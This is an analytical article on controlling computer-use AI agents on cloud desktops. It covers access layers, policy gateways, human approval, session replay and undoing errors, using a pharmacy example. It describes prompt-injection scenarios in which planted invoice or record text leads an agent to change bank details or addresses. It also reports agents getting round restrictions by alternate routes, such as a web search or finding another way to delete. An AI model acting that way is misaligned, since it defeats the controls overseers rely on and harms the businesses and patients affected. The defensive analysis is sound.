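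The insurer's log would show only the employee. If the website used the company's single sign-on, Entra would at least record that a human account had signed in from an agent's machine, and the company could probably flag or block such sign-ins. With a separate password, Entra isn't involved in the sign-in. This is a small example of the problem of governing agents across different providers and applications. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved that problem.

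Resetting the machine at the end of the session should delete the cookie. Until then, the agent can do anything on the site that the employee can, unless the site signs her out. She may have signed in to approve one refill and left the agent able to view every patient's claims.

AWS's *Provide agents access to WorkSpaces* describes observers who can watch a session and stop the agent, but those abilities don't include typing into the session. A person could type a password there only if the customer had another way for them to use the keyboard. With on-behalf-of sign-in, if that person was the employee the session already ran for, the agent would at least act under the same person's authority on the desktop and the website. It would still gain access to an outside site that the company may never have meant to include.

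If a manager took over an employee's cloud desktop to sign in to a website with his own password, the agent would then have the employee's authority on the desktop and the manager's on the website. It could prepare a claim as the employee and approve it as the manager. A log that identified only the employee and the agent would not show the manager's involvement unless it also recorded the takeover.

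It is safer for the employee to complete the step that needs her authority and sign out before returning control to the agent. This works for approving a single refill, but not if the agent needs the insurer's website for the next 40 minutes. In that case, the pharmacy should ask the insurer to give the agent its own account, limited to the claims it handles. If the insurer refuses, the pharmacy must either lend the agent an employee's login or have the employee do that part of the work.

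## What the agent may do, and where the limit is enforced

Even if the insurer gives the refill agent its own account, the pharmacy still has to limit what its agents do everywhere else. It can restrict account permissions, refuse the agent a sign-in, leave a program off the desktop, block a web address or set rules inside an application. An action goes through only if none of these controls stops it.

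An agent's effective authority is the set of actions that every layer allows:

account ∩ sign-in policy ∩ installed software ∩ network rules ∩ application

For the pharmacy chain's invoice agent, the layers might work out like this:

| Action | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Enter the wholesaler's invoice | Nothing |
| Approve a payment | The account, which lacks the permission |
| Open the payroll site | The sign-in policy, which refuses a token for that site |
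| Run an administrative script | The installed software, which doesn't include PowerShell |
| Upload the supplier list to an unknown website | The network rules |
| Enter the same invoice twice | The accounting program, which rejects repeated invoice numbers |
| Change the wholesaler's bank details | Nothing |

The agent can still change bank details because it works for the purchasing department. A company can easily overestimate how much its layers of control restrict the agent. A layer has no effect on an action that doesn't pass through it, and if it lacks the information to tell two actions apart, it has to allow both or block both.

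### Microsoft's layers

Windows 365 for Agents checks an agent's pool assignment before the agent signs in to a desktop. An administrator uses Intune to choose which agents may check out machines from a pool, and other agents can't get one. The check depends only on the agent's identity and the pool, so it can't allow access to invoices while blocking access to bank details. Separate pools make the check more useful. If one pool's image contains only the accounting program and another's only the pharmacy program, the refill agent can be assigned only to the pharmacy pool and never get a desktop with the accounting program.

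Conditional Access, the part of Entra that applies sign-in policies, then determines whether the agent gets a token. According to Microsoft, the decision depends on which account requests the token and which service it is for. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists further signals for an agent's user account, the kind of account that Cloud PC sessions use. These include the operating system, the device, the network location and the estimated likelihood that someone has compromised the agent. The policy can block the agent or require a device that meets the company's security settings. It cannot require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as a company might for an employee.

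Microsoft added the device requirement to its agent desktops in the week of 1 June 2026. The requirement should stop an attacker from using an agent's stolen sign-in details on an ordinary laptop, but it does not help when planted text misleads an agent on an approved machine.

Entra checks Conditional Access policies when it issues or renews a token, although some services can also respond to certain events almost immediately. A click inside an accounting program that is already open normally doesn't trigger a token request, so Entra doesn't check it against those policies. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of every agent's request as "continuously verified".

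A company can also leave its agents out of its policies by mistake. Neither a policy for "all users" nor one for agent identities covers agents' user accounts, which Entra treats as a separate type of account. If no policy applies to an agent, Microsoft allows all its token requests. A pharmacy that restricted sign-ins for "all users" before it bought agents would therefore have no such restrictions on the agents. Conditional Access also has no effect on services that accept an API key (a fixed credential for programs) or on an old application with its own list of passwords.

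Once the session is running, Windows and Microsoft's Edge browser enforce the device policy that the administrator has set in Intune. This lets the company control programs, files and settings, for instance by stopping a program from starting or requiring antivirus software. Microsoft says that sensitivity labels and data-loss rules from Purview, its data-governance service, apply to agents much as they do to employees. A data-loss rule might stop the agent from copying a confidential file to a personal storage site. But Windows does not distinguish a click that enters an invoice from one that changes a bank account.

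The network layer, Global Secure Access, filters web traffic by site category and address and blocks known threats. For agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, a preview feature can also control file uploads and downloads. Microsoft applies that feature's rules through one profile for the whole organisation, so giving the invoice agent access to the wholesaler's website would also give access to other agents under that profile. An address filter can't block a single button on a page it allows.

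The remaining place to enforce the limit is the application, because only the accounting program has a record that a click approved invoice 4471 for $840. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* (2026) describes applying the same access lists to AI agents as to ordinary users of the company's workflow software. The database in AWS's Sales and Finance example also enforces permissions itself. According to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026), a check on the employee's token can also reject her request before the agent runs. These designs work only as well as the application's rules. If the accounting program lets every clerk change bank details, it will let an agent with a clerk's role change them too.

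A company that gets most of these layers from one provider also relies on that provider's word that they work. Van der Hout, the Forrester analyst, told Observer that customers of any major cloud provider should think about independent assurance, including ways to test the provider's controls.

### What a click means

Suppose the pharmacy chain lets another agent approve payments, but only below $1,000. The agent opens an invoice and requests a left click at (640, 655). The request doesn't include the payment amount, so to apply the rule, a filter between the model and the desktop would have to work out that the "Approve" button is at that position, which invoice is open and how much it is for. If the agent instead selected the button with the Tab key and pressed Enter, its requests wouldn't include a position either.

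*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that a click carries little meaning but may confirm a destructive operation. A typed command is often easier to audit, though it usually has more direct power over files, networks and programs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty of enforcing limits on agents to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can restrict which folders a browser writes to, while the browser controls which cookies it sends to each website. Each layer enforces the limits for which it has the relevant information. An agent turns a broad instruction directly into clicks and tool calls, with no layer in between that defines operations such as a payment. Enforcing a rule also requires complete mediation, meaning that every way of performing an operation has to pass a check.

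In a preliminary experiment in *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a sandbox for browser agents, an agent got round a restriction on its tool for opening web addresses by searching for the page on DuckDuckGo and clicking on the result. A developer can't list every sequence of clicks that leads to a page, because there are too many. A filter that checks the screen before each click can also fail, because the screen may change between the check and the click.

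A rule on one interface can also miss the same action taken through another. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats clicks, commands and tool calls as different ways of making the same change. If the pharmacy limits a payment tool to $1,000 but leaves the "Approve" button working, the agent can make a $5,000 payment by clicking the button. A rule about the payment itself would cover both routes, but it has to allow for their different defaults, since the button might schedule a payment for Friday while the tool sends it immediately.

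*Secure-CUA* (2026) offers a guarantee for clicks. For each step, the system fixes a short program using only trusted information, such as the user's instruction. Text on the screen can influence the action only through choices written into that program, such as "if the total is below 1,000, click Approve". A grounding model, which matches a description to a place on the screen, then finds the button. The guarantee for the click is

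ℓ ≠ ⊥ ⟹ Target(ℓ) = *d*

where ℓ is the position the system returns, ⊥ means that it returns none, and *d* is the intended target. In words, if the system clicks at all, it clicks on the right thing, whatever untrusted text the screen contains.

The proof assumes that the grounding model is accurate, which is the assumption most likely to fail on unfamiliar software. The guarantee also doesn't cover false information in the invoice. If planted text gives a false total of $900, the program will correctly click "Approve" on a payment it should have refused. The design is still valuable because planted text can't add a step to the program.

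### Checking a tool call before it runs

A typed tool call is much easier to check. The payment might look like this:

*approve_payment(invoice: 4471, supplier: 88, amount: 840)*

A rule can compare 840 with 1,000 and block the call before it runs. This works only if the tool pays the sum in the *amount* field. If the tool pays the invoice total instead, the rule has checked the wrong number.

AWS sells a service for such rules, called Policy in AgentCore. When Amazon announced it in December 2025, it gave the example of blocking refunds above $1,000. AWS announced the general release on 3 March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The customer attaches rules to a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway checks each request. According to AWS, the gateway blocks any request that no rule allows.

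In December 2026, at re:Invent, AWS previewed Greenlight, which helps companies write these rules and find mistakes in them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then looks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the company can see which past calls the change would have blocked. The approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the program that runs the agent, so the agent can't edit them.

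Greenlight finds mistakes through automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to check every possibility in a model of the system. A tester might try payments of $500, $999 and $1,001, whereas automated reasoning treats the amount as an unknown and searches for any value that the policy permits but the company's requirement forbids. Suppose the company requires every payment to be below $1,000. If one policy rule permits payments below $1,000 but another permits payment of any overdue invoice, the search would return a counterexample, such as an overdue invoice for $5,000. If no counterexample exists, the result is a proof that the policy meets the requirement in the model.

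At re:Invent, Garman said that the logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. His colleague Bice said more carefully, in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. For example, an agent limited to $1,000 per payment can still pay an $1,800 invoice in two instalments of $900. To prevent this, the company needs a rule about the total paid on each invoice, and the checker needs a record of earlier payments.

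In support of Greenlight, Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 loops. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But Greenlight addresses only forbidden actions, which are only some of an agent's errors, so it may not improve those odds much. An agent can approve the wrong $400 invoice without breaking any rule about amounts, and an agent whose call is blocked still hasn't finished its task.

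It also gets much less information when the agent clicks. If the company routes calls to AWS's click tool through the gateway, a rule could presumably forbid all clicks, but it couldn't forbid only the click that approves a $5,000 payment, because the call contains coordinates and no amount. If the agent connects to the desktop directly, the gateway doesn't check its clicks at all. Greenlight also blocks network destinations by default, but a sandbox around the agent's code probably wouldn't control a browser on a separate desktop.

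The company could close the gap by turning off computer input and leaving the agent only screenshots and forwarded tools. The agent could then read the invoice on the screen but pay it only through *approve_payment*. If the company also routed that tool through the gateway, the rule would apply to every payment the agent made. But someone would have to build the tool first, and companies usually resort to the screen because no such tool exists.

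*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such tools for websites as "web verbs", typed functions that can carry conditions, such as "the invoice is unpaid", and tags for policy rules. A verb may call an API or run a maintained script that operates the page. The same approach could work for an old desktop program. The agent would call *approve_payment* and an RPA script would do the clicking, so the agent would never choose a coordinate. The script would break whenever the form changed, but a payment that fails is usually easier to fix than one that goes to the wrong account. The proposal rests on case studies, and using it across the web would require common standards and people to maintain the verbs.

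### Roles designed for employees

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Business software rarely comes close to this because its roles are designed for employees. An accounts clerk can change bank details and approve small payments because she needs to do both at some point in the year, and nobody would adjust her permissions for each invoice. An agent's job may be to process a single invoice, and it would need almost none of the clerk's permissions for that.

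Microsoft (2026) recommends designing agents' roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams or organisation charts. It also recommends separate roles for reading and changing data. It gives a believable account of how agents get too much access. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they grant more access than the new work needs and rarely go back to reduce it.

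Permissions that look safe one at a time can also be dangerous together, even when the layers around each program narrow what an agent can do there. If the invoice agent can read the wholesaler's prices in one program and send e-mail from another, it can send the prices to a competitor. Reviewing either program alone would not reveal this risk, so Microsoft advises companies to analyse an agent's permissions as a whole.

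If the pharmacy's old accounting program offers only two roles, "clerk" and "manager", the company can't create a role for entering invoices. It could have the agent prepare entries in a separate file for the clerk to import, which keeps the agent out of the program but gives the clerk more work.

Employee roles also rely on people being fairly slow. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* explains that BeyondCorp, Google's influential approach to company security, assumed a person working at a device at human speed. A pharmacist who may open any patient's record might open a hundred in a day. An agent with the same permission that opened one every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour night. An ordinary access list can't limit the number of records opened, so the pharmacy would need a separate limit for the agent.

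Garman's rule is that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that he included the rule in a post on 23 November that argued for engineered controls rather than a "kill switch". The rule stops an employee from using an agent to get round her own restrictions, as when the clerk asks it for her manager's salary. It doesn't stop an outsider from using the agent to exploit permissions that she does have. The company trusts her with bank details partly because she would probably call the wholesaler about a suspicious change. An agent might not call, so it should have access to bank details only when the task is to change them.

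The ceiling doesn't fit some work. Nobody operates the nightly refills, so no employee's permissions could serve as the maximum. Microsoft also gives the example of an agent that uses a text-messaging service that users can't access. Garman's rule, read strictly, would forbid this. Yet a narrow tool that sends one fixed reminder to the number on a patient's file seems safer than giving every employee access to the whole messaging service so that the agent can inherit it. The ceiling is a sensible check on work that an employee requests, but the company should start from what the task needs.

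### Permissions outside the access list

A website's owner may prohibit agents even if the login works. The insurer, for example, might give the pharmacy a valid account but ban automated access in its terms of use. Software licences can also restrict the agent. A licence priced by the number of named users may require the pharmacy to pay for the agent as another user, and one that prohibits shared accounts may bar the agent from using the clerk's. An administrator can assign Microsoft 365 licences to an agent's user account, which gives the agent a mailbox and a calendar. Those licences don't cover the other programs on the same desktop, so the pharmacy has to check each contract.

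Some websites try to detect agents regardless of what their terms say. Biometric Update reports that Seon, a fraud-prevention company, can recognise 17 named AI agents and also identify agents that don't declare themselves. A business can then let low-risk requests through and require more proof of identity for others.

Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets an agent attach a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which the website checks to verify the agent's provider. The signature doesn't establish that the user authorised a particular action. If the insurer's website receives a signed request to cancel a patient's claim, either an employee or planted text may have prompted the agent to send it. The website can still refuse a signed request. On a rented desktop, where the model, the orchestrator and the browser may come from three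 companies, it may be unclear which company should sign.

The data on the screen may belong to people who have no part in the arrangement. A pharmacist's right to read a patient's record doesn't automatically allow the pharmacy to send a screenshot of it to the company that runs the model. US health-privacy rules generally require a pharmacy to have a contract with any company that handles patients' data on its behalf. The pharmacy may also have promised the wholesaler to keep its prices confidential. Purview's rules may help with labelled files, but Microsoft's security overview doesn't explain whether they also inspect the screenshots that leave a Cloud PC. It is safer to keep unnecessary data off the screen, for example by giving the agent a view of the record without the diagnosis.

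An access list may also lack an end date. Microsoft (2026) warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice. It recommends keeping an agent's account stable but granting extra permissions only for a particular task and withdrawing them automatically afterwards. For an invoice, the permission could last until the agent has entered it, or until six in the evening if something goes wrong. A refill that waits from Monday to Thursday for an insurer's approval is harder, because a permission covering all three days would be unused for most of that time. The pharmacy should instead grant a separate permission for each of the two short sessions.

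Token expiry also limits the damage when a company withdraws access in a hurry. Because Conditional Access mostly acts when Entra issues or renews a token, an existing token may keep working after an administrator has blocked the agent. If tokens last an hour, the agent could keep its access for most of an hour. Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent before they need to, and to make sure that doing so invalidates its tokens.

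## How people watch, interrupt and review the agent

Being able to disable an agent helps only if somebody notices that it needs disabling. A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the session live, interrupt it by taking over or revoking access, or review a record afterwards. Timing determines what each of these can prevent. Suppose planted text in an invoice leads the pharmacy chain's agent to save a new bank account for the wholesaler on Monday and then e-mail the wholesaler's price list to a stranger. The next payment run is on Friday.

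| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | What it can only reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The new account or the e-mail, if that step needs approval | Mistakes in earlier steps, such as opening the wrong invoice |
| Live observation | Nothing, unless the observer can also interrupt | The new account and the e-mail, as they happen |
| Takeover or revocation | Whatever the agent would have done next, such as the e-mail | The account it has already saved |
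| Review afterwards | Later consequences, such as Friday's payment | The new account and the e-mail |

A review before Friday can therefore still prevent the theft. A company can give reviewers more time by holding payments to any recently changed account for a few days, but it can't do this for an e-mail that has already been sent.

### Approval before an action

Microsoft is previewing approval requests for agents built with Copilot Studio. When an agent needs confirmation or missing information, Microsoft e-mails the designated reviewer, who answers Yes or No or types the information. The run pauses until the reviewer answers, and stops if nobody answers before the deadline given in the e-mail. Stopping is a safe default for a payment, but a patient might wait days for a refill because the reviewer was on holiday.

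The main weakness of these requests is that the model has to trigger them. Microsoft warns that the agent may not ask when a person would want it to, and tells customers not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe. An agent misled by planted text may treat the wholesaler's new bank account as routine and not ask. Even without an attacker, the agents in XLANG Lab's tests often guessed when they should have asked. A fixed rule outside the model, such as one that holds every call to a payment tool, is a more dependable trigger.

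A reviewer who refuses an action should also explain why. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that an agent without permission to delete a database looks for another way to reach the same goal, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He said that giving the agent the reason, for example that deletion would disrupt a live system, produced much better results. The article includes no figures, but the advice is easy to follow. A reviewer answering Microsoft's confirmation request, for instance, could type the reason along with "No".

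### Live view, takeover and revocation

On Windows 365 for Agents, a customer's application can show the agent's screen as live video, in either a view-only or an interactive mode. In interactive mode, a supervisor can take over the mouse and keyboard, correct something and go back to watching. Microsoft suggests takeover for complex decisions and for entering credentials, though typing an employee's password into a website can leave the agent with that employee's access to it.

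Microsoft's feature for people to "observe and co-drive" always gives control to the last person who asks for it. If a manager asks while a pharmacist is correcting a dose, the manager gets the keyboard. Microsoft doesn't state in its overview whether the agent's own clicks stop during a takeover. If they don't, the agent and the person in control will both be moving the same pointer. A careful developer would pause the orchestrator before a person takes over, and make the agent take a new screenshot before it continues.

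The viewer's *stop* command ends the screen sharing but apparently not the agent's work. To stop the agent, the application would have to halt the orchestrator or check in the machine. If the video connection drops, the viewer tries to reconnect three times and then stops trying. The agent works over a separate channel, so it presumably keeps working unwatched.

AWS can let observers stop an agent but not take over from it. An administrator sets a whole stack to VIEW_ONLY, VIEW_STOP or DISABLED. In the first two modes, observers can watch the desktop in a browser. VIEW_STOP also lets them immediately remove the agent's access to the session, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In DISABLED mode, the agent runs with nobody able to watch. Removing access is simpler than takeover and makes it clear who controls the desktop. But the employee may be left with a half-finished order on a desktop she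 can't type into, and she then has to work out from the pharmacy program how far the agent got.

Either kind of interruption requires a person to react in time. If the agent sends its actions one by one, an observer may have several seconds after the new account number appears on the screen before the agent clicks "Save". If it sends the typing and the click as one batch, with the half-second pause used in Anthropic's sample code, the observer may have about one second. Live observation works better for slow mistakes, such as when an agent has opened the wrong customer's file and is about to spend ten minutes in it.

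### Linking a request to its results

Investigators often learn the most by comparing what a person asked for with what the agent did. Microsoft links the prompt and the sign-in logs with security events from Defender, its threat-detection product, and with Purview's record of the data the agent used. If the clerk's prompt was "enter this invoice" and the session also changed a supplier's record, the mismatch points to planted text or an overreaching agent. If her prompt mentioned the new bank account, the investigator should ask her where she got the account details.

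When a supervisor takes over from the agent, her clicks go into a Windows session that belongs to the agent's account, so an old accounting program would probably record them as the agent's. To tell her actions from the agent's, an investigator would need to know when she took control and when she released it.

AWS records agent sessions in CloudTrail, but it records individual tool calls only if the customer sets up a trail for "data events". A pharmacy that doesn't do this may know that an agent was connected from 10:02 to 10:09 but have no list of its clicks. Even a complete list of clicks is hard to interpret without screenshots.

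### Replays made from screenshots

Microsoft and AWS both offer session replay. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product, shows a series of screenshots that a reviewer can step through, with the type, position and time of each action beside them. It also lists the programs and websites the agent used and the credentials it used there. AWS added session replay in November as a public preview. Kerravala describes it as a video made from screenshots, with a plain-language transcript, which AWS stores in the customer's own S3 storage.

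According to 최, AWS takes each screenshot just before the agent acts. This is sensible, because the reviewer sees roughly what the agent saw. But the replay misses anything that appears and disappears between two actions. If the agent acts every six seconds, a warning shown for one second at a random moment has a one in six chance of being captured. The chance is lower for warnings that appear immediately after a click, as they often do, because a brief one would be gone before the next screenshot.

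The replay can also mislead if a pop-up covers "Submit" just after the screenshot is taken, because the screenshot still shows a click on "Submit". If the agent's last action is a click, a screenshot taken before it can't show the result. The replay also omits work that never appears on the screen, such as a file uploading in the background or an order placed by a direct tool call. Continuous video would show the brief warning and the pop-up but not the upload, so the reviewer would need the tool log and the network records for that.

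### Who writes the transcript

A reviewer with little time will read the transcript first and may never watch the replay, so the transcript is useful to them only if it shows errors the agent didn't recognise. Microsoft's transcript includes the agent's reasoning messages. If planted text has convinced the agent that the wholesaler changed banks, its message may read "Updating the account as the supplier requested". An investigator can use that message to work out how the attack worked, but a hurried reviewer would see an ordinary explanation.

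AWS's replay includes an AI-written summary. 최 doesn't report which model writes it or whether that model receives the agent's own messages. A summary based on those messages would repeat the agent's mistakes.

Anthropic faced a similar choice when it built an automatic checker that decides whether to allow each risky command from Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Otherwise, the agent might talk the checker into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. When Anthropic gave the checker that information as well, it became worse at catching agents that overstepped.

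Only part of this design can be used for desktop transcripts, because the model writing the transcript needs the screenshots to make sense of the clicks. Those screenshots may contain the planted text that misled the agent, which could mislead this model too. The accounting program's record of what changed is probably the best independent evidence. A company could test the transcripts by comparing a few dozen with that record, including some from sessions in which its own testers had planted false instructions.

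### What happens to attention

Brandwine argues that people who approve agents' actions over and over soon stop checking them. They begin by doing a good job, he said, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them with a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. He calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible follows, and the shortcuts become normal practice. He would rather have automatic limits on each agent and a named person who answers for the outcome. His employer, Amazon, sells tools for setting such limits, so it gains if customers agree. The analogy with nurses also doesn't establish how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents' actions.

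Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that people are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presented before starting work is more informative, and suggests that users do read some requests. This comparison is still loose, since a user may reject a safe plan simply because she wants something else.

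Anthropic also ran an experiment that directly measured people's attention to permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

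Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits Brandwine's argument, although testers who click through quickly may also reach 50 requests more often, which would make the effect of fatigue look larger than it is. But Brandwine describes people who do a good job at first, and these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Shorter shifts or more breaks would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

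The study is limited evidence about a pharmacy. Anthropic commissioned it and used it to support a product decision, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. A pharmacist asked to approve a tenfold dose might do much better than a tester approving a line of code, or worse if the request showed only a position on the screen. The 13.6% figure is a reason to worry about routine approvals, but it shouldn't be used to estimate a pharmacist's error rate.

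Many people also avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If a company requires approval for every action, its employees may stop reviewing actions individually.

### Approval at a few steps

This evidence doesn't rule out requiring approval for a small number of important actions. The refill from the start of this account takes nine clicks and keyboard entries. If the agent processes 60 refills a night and a pharmacist has to approve every click and entry, she gets 540 requests. If she approves only the final submission of each refill, she gets 60, which is still above 50, the point after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. If the pharmacy asks her only about a changed dose, a new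 drug or a patient whose name matches two records, she might get three or four requests, and each would need her judgment.

Amazon itself uses human approval this way. Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* reports that Amazon would keep people involved where absolutely necessary. After a series of outages, Amazon also began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all code changes made with AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. The senior engineer reviews the finished change rather than every command that produced it. In a report for which it interviewed 154 executives, AWS advises companies to start with human approval and give an agent more freedom once it proves reliable (Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits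 of enterprise security governance*).

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An earlier version of its automatic checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so automatic checking also needs another safeguard. Clubic points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, with no exception for fast or repetitive work.

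The wording of approval requests probably matters as much as the number of them. A clerk who sees only "Continue?" has nothing to check, whereas "Change the wholesaler's account from one ending 302 to one ending 915?" at least gives her a reason to telephone the wholesaler. The account numbers should come from the accounting program, because a misled agent might describe the change as a correction to the address. The clerk should take the wholesaler's telephone number from the company's own records, since the invoice may be false.

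### Reviewing 400 hours

Agents can produce more recordings than people have time to watch. If 50 agents each work for eight hours, they produce 400 hours of recordings a day. Watching these at four times normal speed takes 100 hours, a full working day for more than 12 people. A replay made only of screenshots is quicker. If each agent takes one action every six seconds, with one screenshot per action, there are 240,000 screenshots, which would take about 33 hours to view at two a second. Few people could spot a wrong digit in an account number at that speed.

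Sampling makes the work manageable. At two minutes each, the 50 agents process 12,000 refills a day. A random 5% sample contains 600 of them and takes five hours to view at four times normal speed. The chance of missing a problem depends on how often it occurs:

- If one refill is wrong, the sample misses it 95% of the time.
- If 20 refills contain the same error, the sample misses all of them about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).
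- If the reviewer also overlooks half the errors in front of her, she misses all 20 about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰).

Random samples are thus good for finding an agent that regularly misreads a form, but not a single planted instruction. To find one, the pharmacy should choose sessions by what happened in them. It could review every session that changed a bank account or a dose, and any that ran unusually long or ended in an error. The pharmacy and accounting programs can identify many of these sessions without anyone watching a recording. Some random review is still worthwhile, because these criteria cover only the signs that somebody thought of in advance.

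### Who may watch the recordings

A recording of the refill agent puts a copy of many patients' records outside the pharmacy program, which normally controls who may read them. An IT technician who can't open that program may be able to open the folder where the recording is stored and see every name and prescription the agent had on its screen. If the supervisor takes over, the recording also captures what she does, including a one-time code if the website displays it as she types. The transcript makes the recordings easier to search and therefore more useful to a thief.

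The settings for excluding screenshots are easy to misread. Microsoft lets a company store its advanced logs without screenshots, but the ordinary transcripts include them regardless of that setting. AWS has separate settings for saving screenshots and for session replay, so turning off only screenshot saving still leaves the replay video, which also shows the screen.

The recordings need their own access rules. A reviewer might be allowed to see only her own department's sessions, and the storage service should log each viewing. The agent's account should have no access to the recordings, since an agent misled by planted text might delete them or send them to somebody.

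The company also has to decide how long to keep these records. Microsoft deletes the advanced logs after seven days by default, although a customer can keep them indefinitely. A wholesaler who hasn't received a payment may not complain for a month, and by then the default would have deleted the replay that showed why. Keeping every screenshot for years would expose far more patients' information if someone broke in. The pharmacy could keep the accounting program's list of changes for years, the pictures for two or three months, and anything connected with a dispute until it is settled.

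## Which errors stay inside the machine

A recording may show the pharmacy that its agent made a mistake, but somebody still has to repair the damage. How much work that takes depends on what the mistake affected. If the agent fills its desktop's disk with downloads, it has changed only the desktop. If it edits a patient's record, it has changed a shared company system, usually a database on another computer. If it sends an order to the wholesaler, it has affected an outside party whose computers the pharmacy doesn't control.

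A reset removes an error's effects only on the desktop. Microsoft returns the machine to its "provisioned baseline", not to its state just before the error. If an agent spends an hour on a stock report, saves it only on the desktop and then deletes half of it by mistake, a reset will erase the remaining half without restoring the deleted one.

### Effects that someone can undo

Where an effect occurs doesn't determine whether anyone can undo it. *POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from classical AI planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the previous state. Few actions that involve other people are reversible in this sense. For agents that work through a screen, *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle category of compensatable actions, which have lasting effects that a second action can counterbalance. For example,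 an agent can send a cancellation after a mistaken message. The first message still exists, but the recipient knows to ignore it. An irreversible action, such as a settled payment, can be neither undone nor counterbalanced.

| Where the effect lands | The pharmacy can probably undo or offset | The pharmacy probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's desktop | A changed Windows setting | The deletion of a report that existed only there |
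| A shared company system | A new address, if the program keeps the old one | A pharmacist's note, overwritten with no copy |
| An outside party | An order that the wholesaler hasn't packed | An e-mail containing a patient's diagnosis |

Some effects become harder to undo over time. A wholesaler might agree to cancel an order on Monday evening but not after its van leaves on Tuesday morning.

### A refill for the wrong patient

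In AWS's pharmacy demonstration, the refill succeeds. A real pharmacy might have two patients named Maria Lopez, one born in 1958 and the other in 1985. Suppose the younger woman requests a refill, but the agent clicks on the older woman's row and orders a drug from her record. AWS points out that the application "doesn't know an agent is driving it", so it accepts the order as it would a pharmacist's and shows a confirmation number, and the agent reports success.

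The reset clears the desktop, but the wrong order remains in the pharmacy's database. A working pharmacy couldn't keep its records on the desktop, because a reset would delete every correct order from that session along with the wrong one.

The agent's account doesn't stop the order either, because a refill agent has to be able to order for any patient. A permission limited to one patient could stop it. If the request included the younger woman's patient number, the orchestrator could obtain access to her record alone, and an order from the wrong record would fail. The pharmacy program would have to support single-patient permissions, which an old program with only two roles can't do.

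An approval step helps only if it shows the pharmacist the right facts. The request "Refill for Maria Lopez?" looks correct, but if it also shows the two dates of birth, she has a chance to notice the mismatch, provided she hasn't already clicked through dozens of routine approvals that evening.

The remaining option is the program's own cancellation function, if it has one. Before anyone packs the tablets, cancelling may return them to stock and withdraw the insurance claim. Once the older woman has collected them, the pharmacy can correct its records and phone her, but it can't undo a dose she has taken. Cancelling also doesn't get the younger woman her tablets. Every screen in the session looked normal, so the pharmacy may learn of the error only when she calls to complain.

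### A misled agent with legitimate access

Suppose someone who wants another patient's drugs gets a false note into that patient's record. The note states that the patient has moved and that the pharmacy should update his address before sending his refill. The agent changes the address and orders the refill, and its account has permission to do both.

Isolating the machine makes no difference here, as with the patient list uploaded through a browser. Egress rules don't help this time either, because the agent is working in the program the pharmacy rented the desktop for, and that program has to reach its database.

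Julie Hersum, a consultant at Microsoft, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* that this controlled environment lets agents work "without negatively impacting production systems", meaning the systems a business runs on. Her claim is reasonable for an agent that might crash a computer it shares with other work, but the pharmacy uses its agent to change the patient database, which is also a production system.

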